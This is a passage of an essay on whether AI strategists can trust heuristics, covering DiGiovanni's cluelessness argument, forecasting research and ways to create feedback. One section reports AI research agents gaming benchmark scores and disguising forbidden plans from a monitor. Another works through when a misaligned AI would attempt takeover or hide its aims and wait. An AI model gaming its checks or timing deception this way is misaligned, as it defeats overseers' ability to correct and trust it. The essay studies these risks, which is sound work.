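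AI strategists may lack both relevant experience and reliable feedback. Their past cases don't include the arrival of AI systems more capable than people. Their most regular feedback comes from colleagues, who may already agree with them and reward a judgment because it sounds sensible. Greene raises this worry about public moral controversies, where each side's training may only reinforce the differences between the groups.

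A flexible learning process can also produce a response that is inflexible in use. Greene's example is the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man into its path. People can decide to push him, but they can't make their horror at the idea disappear. A strategist who has learned from years in software that releasing early works well may likewise still feel drawn to do so when a release could do great harm.

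*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related point against Railton. Even if sophisticated learning produces moral intuitions, a philosopher who relies on one in an argument still has to give a reason to trust it. For Railton's lawyer, that reason would be her record with juries.

### DiGiovanni's two grounds for trust

DiGiovanni developed his argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. It concerns impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni argues in three steps:

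1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could work through all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they can't say which act this idealised self would favor.
3. Their understanding really is that coarse for any two acts.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. In the first step, he also answers Thorstad and Mogensen by arguing that a heuristic can justify preferring an act only if people have reason to believe that it tracks the act's consequences.

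This would be absurd if it applied to every choice. Someone about to eat a sandwich can't list everything that might happen, and she may have overlooked some way it could kill her. DiGiovanni thinks she can ignore this possibility for two reasons. She understands the mechanisms well enough, since she knows roughly what bread and cheese do to a body. She also has a record of consistent success in similar cases, because people often eat sandwiches and very rarely die from them.

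Understanding how something works can partly make up for a short record. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, but the Apollo engineers knew how gravity and rockets work, and they had tested most of the equipment on earlier flights. The crew landed safely on the first attempt.

DiGiovanni thinks both grounds are missing in the case of AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control away from people. Nobody has observed the development of AI systems more capable than people, or seen how a campaign for safety measures would affect such systems' behavior. He doesn't think it helps much that a takeover might be only five or ten years away. If AI speeds up technological change enough to cause a takeover that soon, people today may know as little about what is coming as people in 1900 knew about the following century.

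DiGiovanni sees a history of reversals rather than consistent success. He borrows an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in which altruists in the Middle Ages want to benefit the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of promoting science. A modern case is telling people that farm animals are intelligent. This seems good for animals, but some people may respond by eating less beef and more chicken, and it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. He also suspects that early warnings about AI encouraged people to found AI companies.

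These examples show that judgments about large-scale effects can reverse, but not how often. Anyone looking for reversals will find them, and will tend to pass over judgments that have held up, such as the judgment that feeding the hungry in the Middle Ages was good. To estimate the rate, someone would need a list of judgments that people wrote down in advance, including the dull ones.

Gregory Lewis, a critic of the argument, notes that good forecasters beat chance on complicated political questions even when they answer quickly. He thinks similar guesses about which actions are better should also beat chance. DiGiovanni replies that a question such as how long the war in Ukraine will last depends on fairly familiar human and social forces. When the same forecasters estimate the risk from AI, their answers can differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. Good political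 forecasting is therefore only weak evidence that anyone can judge the long-run effect of a grant to an AI laboratory.

### Values that span zero

DiGiovanni gives a strategy a range of values instead of a single expected value. Suppose a funder values a strategy at between −2 and 5, where doing nothing is worth 0. She has reasons for a low figure and reasons for a high one, and any exact way of weighing them would be arbitrary. He doesn't mean that the range contains a right figure she could find by thinking longer. The strategy is better than a guaranteed loss of 2 and worse than a guaranteed gain of 5, but she can't rank it against doing nothing.

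Now suppose she learns that similar strategies have done well in the past, and counts this as worth an extra 0.5. The range becomes

−2 + 0.5 = −1.5 to 5 + 0.5 = 5.5.

The range still includes zero, so she can't say whether the strategy is better than doing nothing. If she had thought the two exactly equal, the extra 0.5 would have made the strategy the better option. With this range, past success would have to be worth more than 2 for her to reach that conclusion.

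The result depends heavily on how low the range starts. If it had started at −0.4, adding the same 0.5 would have made every value positive. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of such a range are also somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks a rough range represents the funder's ignorance better than a precise number. Someone who trusts the strategy can accept his method and still argue that his range is too wide.

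Two options can sometimes be compared even when their ranges overlap. Suppose the funder can make the same grant with or without a launch party that costs 0.5 and achieves nothing. The grant is worth −1.5 to 5.5 without the party and −2 to 5 with it. These ranges mostly overlap, but the grant without the party is better however she weighs the unknown effects, because those effects are the same in both cases. Few real choices between strategies are this clear, and DiGiovanni would say that even cancelling a party could have unknown effects.

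### Doing what worked before

Meta-extrapolation is DiGiovanni's term for copying strategies that turned out well in past cases where people had to act without knowing the most important considerations. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons but might have guessed that promoting peace, wisdom and good institutions was important. Tomasik thinks this suggests that these may be among the best things to promote today.

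DiGiovanni agrees that such cases are evidence, but thinks they are weak evidence. The two centuries after 1800 brought many surprises, but human welfare still depended mostly on how people behave and how their economies and governments work, which an altruist in 1800 knew something about. A future shaped by AI systems that settle other planets may depend on very different things. DiGiovanni therefore treats Tomasik's evidence like the extra 0.5, which shifts the range but leaves zero inside it.

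He gives a similar answer to people who prefer strategies backed by simple arguments. The best case for this preference, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that an argument with more steps has more places to go wrong. An act's direct effects are therefore more likely to happen than effects at the end of a long chain. If the less likely effects also tend to cancel out, people can judge an act by its direct effects.

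DiGiovanni replies that indirect effects may be unlikely one by one but still matter a great deal together, and that nobody has good reason to think they cancel out. Suppose that each step in an argument has a 50% chance of holding, and that every effect of a grant would be equally large. The grant has one direct effect, which is good, three possible effects at two steps, and nine at three steps. The expected number of effects is

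direct: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

indirect: 3 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.125 = 0.75 + 1.125 = 1.875.

If the indirect effects are equally likely to be good or bad, they add nothing to the expected value, and the grant is worth 0.5. If 70% of them are bad, they subtract 1.875 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.75, and the grant is worth −0.25. The grant breaks even when about 63% are bad. A funder can therefore rely on the simple argument if she can rule out that more than 63% of the indirect effects are bad. Christiano's defenders would presumably say that she can, because she has no particular reason to expect bad indirect effects. DiGiovanni would answer that she has many reasons to expect good effects and many to expect bad ones, and can't tell how they balance.

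### When every available model is wrong

DiGiovanni says in *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* that the argument from bias and variance is irrelevant when the main danger is a wrong model.

The word "irrelevant" goes too far. The simple rules in Gigerenzer's contests were also wrong models, and they won because their lower variance more than made up for it. But DiGiovanni is right that this advantage can become trivial. The table returns to the earlier example with a true value of 10, and gives each rule's expected squared error if something nobody had thought of changes that value by 20 in one direction or the other:

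| | Complex rule (average 10, variance 9) | Simple rule (average 8, variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True value stays at 10 | 0² + 9 = 9 | 2² + 1 = 5 |
| True value is really 30 | 20² + 9 = 409 | 22² + 1 = 485 |
| True value is really −10 | 20² + 9 = 409 | 18² + 1 = 325 |

If the two changes are equally likely, the simple rule's average error is 405 and the complex rule's is 409. The difference is still 4, but it now hardly matters, because if the true value is −10, a funder who relies on either rule will expect a benefit and make a harmful grant.

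### Reasoning without a map

Greene and DiGiovanni disagree about whether explicit reasoning can replace intuition on unfamiliar problems. Greene thinks someone without reliable intuitions can often reason from an explicit goal and an understanding of which actions are likely to achieve it. For example, a woman who has fished all her life but never for sport can work out that she needs different methods. DiGiovanni thinks explicit reasoning also fails to show which act has the better consequences overall.

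He has two main reasons. First, the outcomes people can list are too coarse, since "humans stay in control of AI" could describe a wonderful future or a terrible one. Second, their lists leave out some outcomes, and the ones they think of may not be typical, for instance because people may be more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting.

Greene could reply that reasoning only has to do better than untrained instinct, but in AI strategy it may not. His sport fisher can draw on what others have learned about which methods catch which fish. A funder who wants AI to go well has no comparable body of knowledge. If she reasons carefully from a false belief about how rivals will react to a new laboratory, she may do no better than someone who relies on instinct.

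Greene and DiGiovanni would also treat a rule such as "do not deceive" differently. Greene thinks unfamiliarity weakens the intuitions behind the rule and gives people a reason to look more at consequences. DiGiovanni thinks impartial reasoning about consequences gives no guidance, which leaves people more room to follow honesty and compassion for other reasons. On his view, a funder may refuse to mislead a regulator simply because misleading them would be dishonest, but she can't claim that refusing will make the distant future better.

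Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, objects that people have to act anyway. He argues that someone forced at gunpoint to guess the exact minute of an event should guess as well as she can, however silly the precision seems. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to choose one act over another, so they may have to decide for some other reason.

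Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman object that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because anyone who says that one method gives better decisions on average has to decide which past problems count and how much. Defenders of heuristics face the same problem. If a rule did well on average across 20 data sets, they still have to argue that AI strategy resembles those data sets.

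### Ngo on instincts and one-off choices

In the spring of 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo defended heuristics in an online exchange with DiGiovanni. He thinks people can decide rationally without modeling the whole future. His first example is someone who only wants her own life to go well. A thousand years ago she could not have known how evolution produced her disgust at certain foods or her anger at certain behavior, but Ngo thinks it would often have been reasonable to follow these feelings. He sees cooperative instincts, such as the instinct to be honest, in much the same way. Following them seems likely to help humanity cooperate and avoid pointless conflict.

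DiGiovanni answered that disgust is trustworthy because survival tested it, and that even someone who knew nothing about evolution could have noticed that people who trusted such feelings tended to survive. Cooperative instincts helped small groups work together, which is a very different task from making the distant future better.

Ngo then pointed out that ordinary people also face unprecedented, one-time choices, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s, how to live during the Cold War, or whether to genetically engineer their children. DiGiovanni replied that these people may have been clueless too, depending on how far ahead they were looking. If their choices were justified, he didn't see why their instincts would be the reason.

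The emigrant is a weaker example than it seems. The choice was new to her, but thousands of people had made it before, and some had written home about how it went. Genetic engineering is closer to AI strategy, but for the same reason there is no known record of people's instincts about it proving right. Ngo's examples do show that people often have to make large decisions without the kind of evidence DiGiovanni asks for, and that few would call all of those decisions arbitrary.

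Ngo also thinks people can learn from mistakes in AI safety. He agrees that some of the movement's actions backfired, but he compares it to an adolescent who is gaining a great deal of experience. One lesson he draws is that better heuristics could have prevented many of the mistakes, and he thinks what the movement learns may matter more than the harm it has done. DiGiovanni asked why this was more likely than the harm outweighing the lessons, or people who still understand too little causing more harm.

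Ngo asked whether people would still be clueless about founding a movement like AI safety if they understood society and politics as well as twentieth-century economists understood the economy. DiGiovanni thought they would, because making the far future go better is so unlike anything such a theory would cover. His standard is demanding, since most people would regard a theory that good as a great help in deciding whether to found a political movement.

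DiGiovanni later gave Ngo a more general reply. He argued that everyone has to simplify, even in easy problems, but that people can't compare two acts when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks this is true of choosing an AI strategy but not of choosing a sandwich. A funder can check her rule by filling in the missing details in several plausible ways. If the rule gives good results in all of them, she has some reason to trust it, though she may have overlooked a detail that matters.

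### The critiques of August 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good effectively, held a week of critiques of DiGiovanni's argument in August 2026. One contribution, *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, accepts that probabilities can be imprecise but doubts that this prevents people from justifying even basic learning.

One argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps, such as staying alive, gathering resources and learning more, are useful for almost any goal. If people could in principle stop being clueless about some choices, it seems strange that they could have no reason to take the steps needed to do so.

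In DiGiovanni's example of how learning could backfire, someone spends her evening studying whether an intervention is robust instead of reflecting on virtue ethics, and this leads her to attempt something worse than she would otherwise have done. According to the critique, this can happen, but people face the same risk when they learn about anything else, and there is no apparent reason why impartial altruism should make learning uniquely risky.

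The critique also includes two qualifications. Some people with imprecise probabilities may have to pay to avoid free information, and new information can make a range of probabilities wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a funder thinks the chance that a laboratory makes the world safer is somewhere between 20% and 80%. A friend who knows the truth tosses a fair coin out of sight, so the funder gives heads a chance of exactly 50%. The friend then truthfully tells her that the coin shows heads if the laboratory makes the world safer and tails if it doesn't. If the coin had landed the other way, the friend would have told her the reverse. The funder must now widen her estimate for heads from exactly 50% to the same 20% to 80% range she gives the laboratory.

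Dilation is a real drawback of using ranges, but it only weakly supports the claim that learning in general is no better than not learning. A funder who finds out that a laboratory has broken its last three safety promises has learned something useful about the fourth. DiGiovanni would have to reply that the funder still can't say whether acting on this makes the whole future better, but the lesson is clear enough for someone who only wants to avoid being cheated.

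Other readers had raised related doubts in June. Robi Rahman argued that if a new discovery shows which way people's estimates are biased, they should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests biases in several directions, with no clear overall correction. Elias Schmied wasn't convinced that the dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the obvious benefits, though neither side has a way to measure those dangers.

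The argument has changed what some people work on. One participant in the forum discussion, who works on animal welfare, said that without DiGiovanni's posts they would have been much more likely to work on AI safety.

### Avoiding catastrophe in the coming decades

Many people who work on AI strategy want to prevent a disaster that would kill or subjugate people who are alive now or soon will be, rather than maximise the total value of everything that will ever happen. DiGiovanni states his conclusion for impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and he thinks people can still act on narrower ones. But he thinks people's intuitions are too imprecise to judge whether AI takeover can be avoided in the near term. The table separates the doubts that apply only to the wider aim from those that apply to both aims.

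| Source of doubt | Making the whole future better | Avoiding an AI catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a surviving civilisation would do more good than harm | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| How humanity would affect other civilisations in space | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| How AI systems more capable than people would behave | Applies | Applies |
| How rival companies and governments would react to a strategy | Applies | Applies |

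Suppose a security grant would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 to 3 percentage points. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophe can support the grant without choosing a number in that range, because any reduction is an improvement. But someone who wants the best total future also has to know that survival would be good overall, and DiGiovanni thinks nobody can know this.

Now suppose that funding a new laboratory could lower the chance of catastrophe by as much as 3 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. The narrower aim doesn't help here, because the funding could make things better or worse. Many large decisions in AI strategy seem to be like this, including whether to back a pause.

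DiGiovanni's two grounds for trust are then more useful than his general conclusion, because an action can meet them to different degrees. People understand fairly well how to keep thieves from copying a model's files, and banks and armies have long experience protecting secrets. Even so, better security could make a company more willing to build dangerous models. People know much less about how to give an AI system more capable than themselves the goals they want, and they have never done it.

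His answer to Tomasik is also much weaker over a horizon of a few decades. DiGiovanni accepts that promoting peace and good institutions in 1800 would have helped over the next two centuries because people understood some of the forces that mattered. Many of those forces will still matter as long as people run the companies and governments that make the main decisions about AI. A company caught deceiving its regulator in 2027 can expect roughly the same consequences as companies caught in the past. Those past cases would be a much poorer guide if AI systems took over both the company's decisions and the regulator's.

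## The view that AI strategy can be given the feedback it lacks

Hogarth and colleagues treat the scarcity of feedback in AI strategy as something people can change, whereas the views so far treat it as a given. A funder, for example, can arrange to check parts of her judgment about a new laboratory within months. She won't learn from these early results whether the laboratory makes the world safer, but collecting many of them may improve her judgment.

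### Ways of creating feedback

The most direct method is to break a large question into predictions that can be checked fairly soon. In the earlier example, a funder gave a laboratory a 10% chance of raising standards across the industry. She might have got that figure by multiplying three guesses: a 50% chance that the laboratory keeps its early promises, a 40% chance that its rivals then copy its safeguards, and a 50% chance that the copied safeguards still work when AI systems become much more capable.

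0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

She can write down the guesses about promises and copying as dated predictions and check within a year or two whether they came true. Over many grants, she'll learn whether her odds on such things are accurate, but nothing about whether the safeguards will still work.

A decision made in small, reversible steps also serves as a test. A funder might pay a tenth of a grant and wait before paying the rest, or a research team might show its method to three outside groups before deciding whether to publish it. Both learn how people behave when little is at stake, and both can still stop. But few steps are fully reversible. The funder can withhold the next payment but can't close a company that has found other investors, and the research team can't take back what it has shown the three groups.

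In a wargame, people play the laboratories, regulators and governments, and umpires decide what follows from each move. A funder who plays the chief executive of a rival laboratory may want to shorten the safety tests, a reaction she had never considered. But the results depend on the umpires' beliefs, so she can learn from a game what might happen but not how often it would happen.

A computer simulation can give its players hundreds of results in an afternoon. This works well for a problem like saving for retirement, where the programmer can take the odds from decades of market returns. To simulate the launch of a new laboratory, the programmer would have to guess how rivals react, and the players would get quick, clear feedback about that guess rather than about how real rivals behave.

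People can also practice on problems whose answers someone already knows. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes the grantmaker's plan to train its staff with a calibration game, which teaches players how confident to be in their answers. In a typical game, a player gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and then sees the answer. She soon learns to make her ranges wider, though the habit may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Old grant applications would be better practice for a funder, if her colleagues know how the projects turned out and she doesn't.

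*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) suggests that when nobody knows the answers, one can still check whether people give similar judgments to similar cases and different judgments to different ones. A foundation could have its staff score the same proposal twice, some months apart and under different names. If the two scores differ as much as the scores of unrelated proposals do, the scores are mostly noise. If they agree, the staff may still have made the same mistake both times.

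In Klein's premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists possible reasons, such as a quarrel between the founders. This produces criticism of the plan but doesn't show which of these problems will occur. The team can turn each one into a dated prediction and check it later.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that people can improve at this kind of prediction comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Between 2011 and 2015 it competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Each year the organizers posed 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Volunteers gave probabilities, which they could revise until a question closed.

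The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a probability p and it happens, then

Brier score = (1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)².

Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment within the project. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to a course lasting less than an hour. The course taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average independent estimates, and to watch for common biases.

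| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

In the first year another 113 people took a different course, on thinking through scenarios, and did 11% better than the untrained group.

These gains are modest. Someone who gave a 60% chance to every event that happened would score 0.32. A 10% improvement would bring her to 0.288, the score she would get by saying 62%. But an hour is very little time, and the benefit appeared in all four years.

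Both groups could see their scores and rankings, so the experiment tested training, not feedback. Volunteers who returned after a year in the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who made more forecasts per question did better, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that focused practice helps. But people who revised often may also have been using more recent news, or may have been keener to begin with. A funder therefore can't count on getting better at predicting just by keeping score of her predictions.

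Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that, as well as training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together improved accuracy. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, say the project beat the simple average of the crowd because of these methods and better formulas for combining forecasts. The best forecasters were open-minded and knew a lot about world politics, and according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) they saw forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice.

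Comparing an event with similar past events was the principle in the course most clearly linked to accuracy. This should help people predict whether a young company will keep its promises, because there have been many young companies. It helps much less with predicting whether today's safeguards will restrain AI systems far more capable than any that exist. The tournament questions were also short-term, so the results can't show that anyone improved at judging effects decades away.

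### Exploration as a source of feedback

An August 2026 reply to DiGiovanni builds on the idea that people can sometimes get answers by experimenting instead of waiting for events to provide them. It accepts that people can't tell which large interventions make the distant future better, but objects that he compares intervening only with doing nothing, when people could also explore. For instance, they could study the inner workings of AI models, test models in isolation, and look for early signs of dangerous abilities.

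The reply is that this is like the work of early anatomists, who knew nothing of germs and had no guarantee that their work would lead anywhere. Its argument is that people have some chance of getting new feedback if they explore, at the risk of only a limited amount of time, money and computing power, and no chance if they do nothing.

Both halves of this argument are overstated. People who do nothing special still get feedback when other people's AI systems fail in public. Exploration takes time and money, but it can also do harm, because learning how a model works may help developers build a more capable one. The argument is more persuasive for experiments that people can keep small and contained, where it gives a good reason to prefer learning to waiting.

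### Remedies that researchers can score quickly

An alignment failure occurs when an AI model behaves in ways its developers don't want, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Researchers have public tests, called benchmarks, for many of these failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used such benchmarks to give AI agents rapid feedback on proposed remedies for ten alignment failures.

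For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, in this cycle:

1. An agent reads the existing research and the scores of earlier attempts, and proposes a training method.
2. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts.
3. The agent trains a small model with the method for about 30 minutes.
4. Another program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and checks that it hasn't lost general ability.
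5. All five agents see the result and try again.

The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark has closed 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and none of it on another would score zero.

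The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost every failure in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

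The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of many noisy scores will be partly luck. Nobody knows how the researchers would have done with as much feedback, so the comparison can't separate the agents' ability from the advantage of repeated attempts.

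### When a convenient measure teaches the wrong lesson

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving the model. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

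A measure can be misleading even when nobody cheats. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Using several benchmarks helped, but benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use. There are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed yet, and some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

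*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which AI agents produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then build a dangerous system, confident that it was safe.

A funder can mislead herself in a similar way. Suppose she rates laboratories by how many safety papers they publish, because she can count the papers every year. After five years of quick, clear feedback, she'll be good at recognizing laboratories that publish many papers, but not necessarily those that make AI safer. Like the physician who spread typhoid, she may also be more confident than before. She could reduce this risk by using several unrelated measures and keeping one that she never uses to choose grants, much as Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents.

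### Whether to fund the laboratory

Suppose the funder makes a small first payment to the new laboratory and will decide about the rest in 18 months. Before paying, she gives odds on three predictions.

| Prediction | When it resolves | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory signs a contract that lets outside experts test its models before release | After 6 months | Whether it keeps its promises |
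| None of its three main rivals shortens its published testing period | After 12 months | Whether its arrival makes the race more reckless |
| At least two of those rivals adopt a safeguard that the laboratory introduced | After 18 months | Whether it raises standards |

How much she learns depends on whether a careless laboratory would fail the test. Say she thinks there is a 40% chance that the founders are careful. Careful founders would sign the contract with a probability of 90%, and careless ones with a probability of 60%, because they want the next payment. If the founders sign, the chance that they are careful becomes

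(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 50%.

If just 20% of careless founders would sign, it would rise to 75%. She should therefore choose promises that are hard to keep, such as delaying a release when the outside experts find a fault.

Three predictions can't show whether she is a good judge. If she made 60 independent predictions at 80% each, which would take about 20 grants, she would expect about 48 to come true, give or take 3. A result of 40 would be a clear sign of overconfidence. She should also make the same predictions about laboratories she turns down, or her feedback will be as selective as the personnel manager's.

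None of the three predictions tests whether the world will be safer with this laboratory than without it once AI systems are much more capable. Even if two rivals adopt the safeguard, they may have been planning to do so anyway.

The early results are more useful for deciding when to stop. If the laboratory breaks its promises, or no rival copies it, the chance of raising standards falls from 10% to almost nothing, and she can keep the rest of her money. If it keeps its promises and rivals copy it, the chance rises to 50%, but that figure is her untested guess at how likely the safeguards are to still work. If the true figure is 5%, she should have funded scholarships, given the payoffs in the earlier example.

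### A test that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares argue that no amount of practice can prepare people for the most important step in AI development. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides that development into Before and After. Before, an AI system can't kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals, so its developers can learn from their mistakes. After, it could do both, and nobody would survive a mistake to learn from it. Developers therefore need methods that work on the first attempt After, even though they can only test them Before.

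A supplement to the book, which readers debated in the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to making a co-worker named Bob the dictator of a country. People could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so his good behavior reveals little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with some space probes. But they think this takes a thorough understanding of the machine, and that AI researchers lack it.

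An alignment researcher in the same discussion replies that there will be many Bobs. One will do an intern's work, a later one will manage a team of other Bobs, and another may run a town and then a province. The last one could take everyone by surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher expects failures of increasing size, which would give people many chances to learn, even if they didn't use any of them.

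In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) also thinks people will get more than one try if AI improves continuously. Yudkowsky has told her that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap, but she disagrees. According to a review in Lawfare, one question the book leaves open is what happens before the first superhuman system. One commenter on *The problem*, an essay on the same danger, estimates that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover look three times less likely.

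Yudkowsky is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. A system that behaves well because it can't win may look just like one that has good aims, and this could stay true at every step until it can win. The gradualists' reply works only if some systems with bad aims reveal them early.

Whether they would do so depends partly on what they gain by waiting. Suppose that, compared with behaving well, a successful takeover is worth 100 to such a system and a failed attempt costs it 25. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile when

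100p > 25(1 − p), which means p > 0.2.

A system that tried to take over at odds only slightly better than that would fail almost four times in five, and those failures would warn people. But a system that expected its chances to reach 95% would do better to wait. It has less reason to wait if developers will soon replace it with a model that has different aims. The alignment researcher thinks it unlikely that one generation of models would hold off for the benefit of a later one, but nobody has tested this with systems that had a realistic chance of taking over.

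Developers also have to draw the right lesson from a warning. Another commenter worries that they will keep patching the failures they can see and treat the drop in failures as progress, while the underlying problem remains.

The funder's staged payments have the same weakness as Bob's trial in the town. A laboratory that keeps its promises for 18 months does so while it is small and wants her money, so she won't have seen how its founders behave when they lead the industry and no longer need her. The objection matters much less for predictions about whether a committee will pass a clause or a rival will adopt a safeguard, because people can get those wrong and try again.

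## Whether a simple rule needs a track record to be justified

A funder who backs only laboratories whose boards can dismiss the chief executive cannot cite past successes for this rule. Gigerenzer's side of the debate would ask for evidence that it works. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, base norms of good reasoning on empirical studies of how heuristics perform. *Beyond qualified ignorance* likewise treats rationality as a matter of predictive performance when nobody can quantify the uncertainty. Thorstad and Mogensen would not insist on a record of long-run success, and DiGiovanni would accept a good understanding of the mechanism instead.

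### Four ways a rule can earn trust

A rule can earn trust in at least four ways, which need different kinds of feedback and stability.

| How the rule earned trust | Feedback it needs | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Its user learned it from experience | Quick, clear results over many of her own cases | What the cues mean, from her training until now |
| Generations of people kept it because it served them | Effects large enough to change who survived or whom others copied | The conditions that made it useful, up to the present |
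| Researchers tested it on data | Recorded outcomes for many similar cases | The links between cues and outcomes, from the recorded cases to the new one |
| Someone derived it from known features of the task | None about the rule itself, but good evidence for those features | The features it was derived from |

Selection over generations doesn't require anyone to know why a rule works. *Rules of thumb from Holocene to Anthropocene* (Kaaronen et al.) points out that heuristics are typically adapted to the place where people use them and rely on its regularities. The same rule can therefore fail elsewhere without warning. *Can Evolution get us off the Hook?* (2015) gives the example of a gambler who is convinced that a roulette wheel's last few spins affect the next one. His habit of looking for patterns may have served his ancestors well, but its success over generations doesn't make it reliable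 for betting on this wheel. Experienced gamblers learn to overrule this habit.

A rule that someone derives from known features of a task can be justified the first time anyone uses it. Suppose a funder has each proposal scored by two reviewers and uses the average. If the reviewers' errors have the same variance, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

variance of the average = variance of one reviewer × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2.

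If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and averaging halves the variance. The funder can know this without seeing any grant succeed. But if the reviewers read the same blogs and ρ is 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. She can estimate ρ by comparing the reviewers' old scores with how those projects turned out, so the derivation still depends on past feedback about reviewers.

The rule about boards has no comparable derivation. To derive it, she would have to show that boards with this power tend to use it when a laboratory becomes careless, and that using it makes a difference. If she can't show this, she needs a track record or has to admit that the rule is a guess.

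### Choosing between rules

Simple rules often give opposite advice. The usual lists of heuristics include both "imitate the majority" and "imitate the successful". If most funders pay for scholarships but the one with the best record backs new laboratories, a new funder can't follow both rules. She needs a way to tell which one fits her situation. Researchers call this the strategy selection problem.

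Todd and Gigerenzer list conditions under which each heuristic works. In *Cognitive success* (2014), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that such conditions are often impossible to check in advance or not always correct. For example, they recommend relying on name recognition when it is right more than half the time. People can find out how often it is right only by looking at outcomes, and even if it meets that condition, anyone with a better method should use that instead.

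Another recommendation on the list is to use take-the-best when the cues overlap heavily and differ a lot in validity. But Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn constructed some environments where the cues overlap and a weighted sum of them does better, and others where the cues don't overlap and take-the-best does better.

Schurz also sees a dilemma for ecological rationality. If the list named the best method for every possible environment, then "look up your environment and use the method listed" would be a single method that was best everywhere. Supporters of ecological rationality deny that such a method exists, and they are right, because mathematicians have proved that no method of prediction is best in every environment. But this also means that nobody can complete the list.

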